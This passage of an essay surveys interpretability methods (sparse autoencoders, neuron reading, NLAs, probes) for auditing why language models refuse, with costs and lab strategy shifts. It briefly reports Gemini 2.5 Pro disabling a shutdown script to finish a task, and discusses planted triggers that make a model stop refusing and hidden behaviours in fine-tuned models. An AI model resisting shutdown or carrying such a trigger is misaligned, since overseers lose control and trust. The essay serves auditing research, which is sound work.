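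Neither benchmark included a planted change in refusal. A model trained to stop refusing whenever a request contains some unlikely phrase would be a more direct test. It would also be harder, because random prompts would rarely contain the phrase.

### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers developed SAEs because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that this judgement was too pessimistic, and if they are right, an auditor doesn't need an SAE.

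A neuron in a feed-forward block works much like a latent. It has an activation $a_j$, which depends on the residual stream, and a fixed vector $w_j$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that activation. The output of the whole block is

$$h_{\text{ffn}}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j.$$

This sum is exact, so neurons leave no reconstruction error that could contain part of a refusal mechanism. They are also the same for every auditor, so seed stability is not a problem. Attribution needs the same three passes as before, with $w_j$ in place of the latent's direction. However, neurons don't cover the contributions of the attention blocks, which an SAE on the residual stream includes.

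In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped make the original discovery and now works at Goodfire, thinks it was responding to a V shape common to both. In his account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then comes to detect related things as well. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

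For language models, Cammarata gives rough figures from Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles, because each sign may have its own meaning. About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one function.

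Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, later studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by just 2.9%. Agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron.

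The 95% came from an easy test, because the comparison was with random text and even a vague description like "violence" would separate violent passages from random ones. A stricter test used descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. Putting the simulated activity into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

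Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of its base version also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. So neurons compare with probes much as SAEs do, but they don't require training a dictionary.

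An audit of refusal might still have to cover more than a handful of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though most of them were related to the fact. If refusal is similar, ablating neurons one at a time would show little, as ablating single latents did in Gemma-2-9B. "Related jobs" is also a loose standard for this purpose, because explaining how a weapon works and declining to explain it are closely related, and an auditor has to distinguish them.

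### Do neurons stay readable at a trillion parameters?

Cammarata writes that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. He mentions similar results for Kimi K3 and leaves the details to the companion paper, but Tigges and colleagues mainly measured a model with 35 billion parameters. The claim therefore has much less published support for models with trillions of parameters than for models with tens of billions.

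The best evidence about size comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026). It used the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured what share of neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep on each token to stay within that limit. In all four dense families the share fell with size, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons they had to keep rose, and the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

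Based on these models' published dimensions, that is roughly 14,000 neurons per token in the 270M model and 287,000 in the 27B model. SAEs with an L0 of 100 on each of the 27B model's 62 layers would have only 6,200 active latents per token in total. They would also leave some reconstruction error, so the two descriptions aren't equally complete, but the neurons give an auditor far more to read. However, the 27B model has 100 times as many parameters as the 270M model, so the number of neurons needed grows much more slowly than the model.

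If the claim about trillions of parameters is right, nobody would have to train a dictionary for Kimi K2 or choose its width, and an outsider with enough computing power could start an audit on the day a model came out. The rest of the scale problem would remain. Kimi K2 has about 47 million neurons in its experts, or 94 million poles. At the prices that Paulo and colleagues estimated for latents, labelling them would cost about $19,000 and scoring the labels by detection about $560,000. Agents that run experiments on each neuron would presumably cost more. The auditor would still have to measure causal effects, look for backups and test rare requests.

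It would be no easier to claim that a model has no rare trigger. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, and if 2–4% of them remain unexplained, a rare trigger could involve any of those 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Several researchers doubt the broader argument. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. According to The Information's *The Controversial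 AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The Anthropic results are useful partly because they come from a different company.

### What each tool costs

The table compares the compute each method needs for a dense model with 27 billion parameters. The NLA's training time is the day and a half on 16 GPUs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed for Gemma-3-27B, excluding the initial training on summaries. The other figures use the speed assumed earlier and the dimensions of Qwen3.5-27B, so they are probably several times too low. The last column excludes the 2.7 seconds for running the model itself.

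| Tool | What it needs | GPU time to prepare | GPU time to read 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or refusal direction | 64 labelled requests | 1 second | almost none |
| SAE on one layer | 0.5 billion tokens | 20 hours | 0.04 seconds |
| NLA on one layer | text and summaries | 576 hours | 22 minutes |
| Neurons on all layers | nothing | none | none |

NLAs take a lot of compute to run because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Refusal is an easier case than most because the auditor can read just the last few tokens of each request. Describing ten tokens from each of 1,000 requests would take about 11 minutes.

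Model size matters much more for an NLA than for an SAE. An SAE for one layer of Kimi K2 would have about 1.6 billion parameters at the usual ratio. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model would need a full copy of the model and two-thirds of another, or about 1.7 trillion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many. A frontier laboratory can afford that for an important investigation, as Anthropic has shown, but few outsiders could.

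### Why the laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs lower priority in March 2025, and that December it gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they now choose a concrete safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

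They object that much of the work in 2024 aimed at better reconstruction with fewer active latents, when nobody knew what a given improvement was worth. They don't blame scale, and write that nothing broke when researchers applied SAEs to frontier models. They learned more from testing SAEs on real tasks, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model forget something, and the results were mostly disappointing. They note that even in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAE latents did no better than simple steering vectors.

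They also give an example in which the simplest method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. An auditor who finds a strange refusal could likewise try rewording the request before examining sparse autoencoder features.

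Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team used to aim at decomposing models fully into interpretable components, and now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text is going well. But most of his reasons concern urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less, and Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that needed investigating quickly.

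Both decisions are evidence about which research will produce useful results soonest, but only weak evidence about what SAEs can eventually do. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected basic research may produce the largest discoveries, and that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. However, a complete list of the causes of refusal is closer to the old goal than to the new one, so auditors who want such a list can expect less help from these two laboratories.

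### The case for keeping SAEs

The best argument for SAEs is that they need no labels and can find things nobody thought to look for. Nanda and colleagues accept this and still call SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery. They advise building a dataset once there is a clear thing to study.

An SAE can reveal flaws in a dataset before anyone suspects them, as it did in the work behind DeepMind's own negative result. While comparing probes for harmful intent, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents their SAE probes had chosen and noticed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. They removed these differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned them and done worse. The researchers thought they could have found the problem in other ways, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can expose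 similar flaws. Still, this use of SAEs matters for auditing refusal, which depends on datasets of harmful and harmless prompts.

NLAs and neurons need no labels either, so this argument for SAEs is weaker than it was in 2025. SAEs still have some clear advantages over NLAs. A latent is the same object every time, whereas an NLA may describe the same activation differently each time. An auditor can therefore count how often a latent is active over a million transcripts, compare it between two versions of a model, and ablate it. SAEs also take less compute to run, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that SAEs and probes might scale to every token of a training run, while NLAs can't. They used SAE latents to check their NLAs' descriptions.

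Neurons are the more serious alternative to SAEs, because they share these advantages and need no training. SAEs still give a much shorter list of active components on each token, and they also cover the output of the attention blocks. That may make an SAE worth using on a 27-billion-parameter model that already has a public one. For a trillion-parameter model without one, an outside auditor would do better to start with varied prompts, a refusal direction and the model's own neurons.
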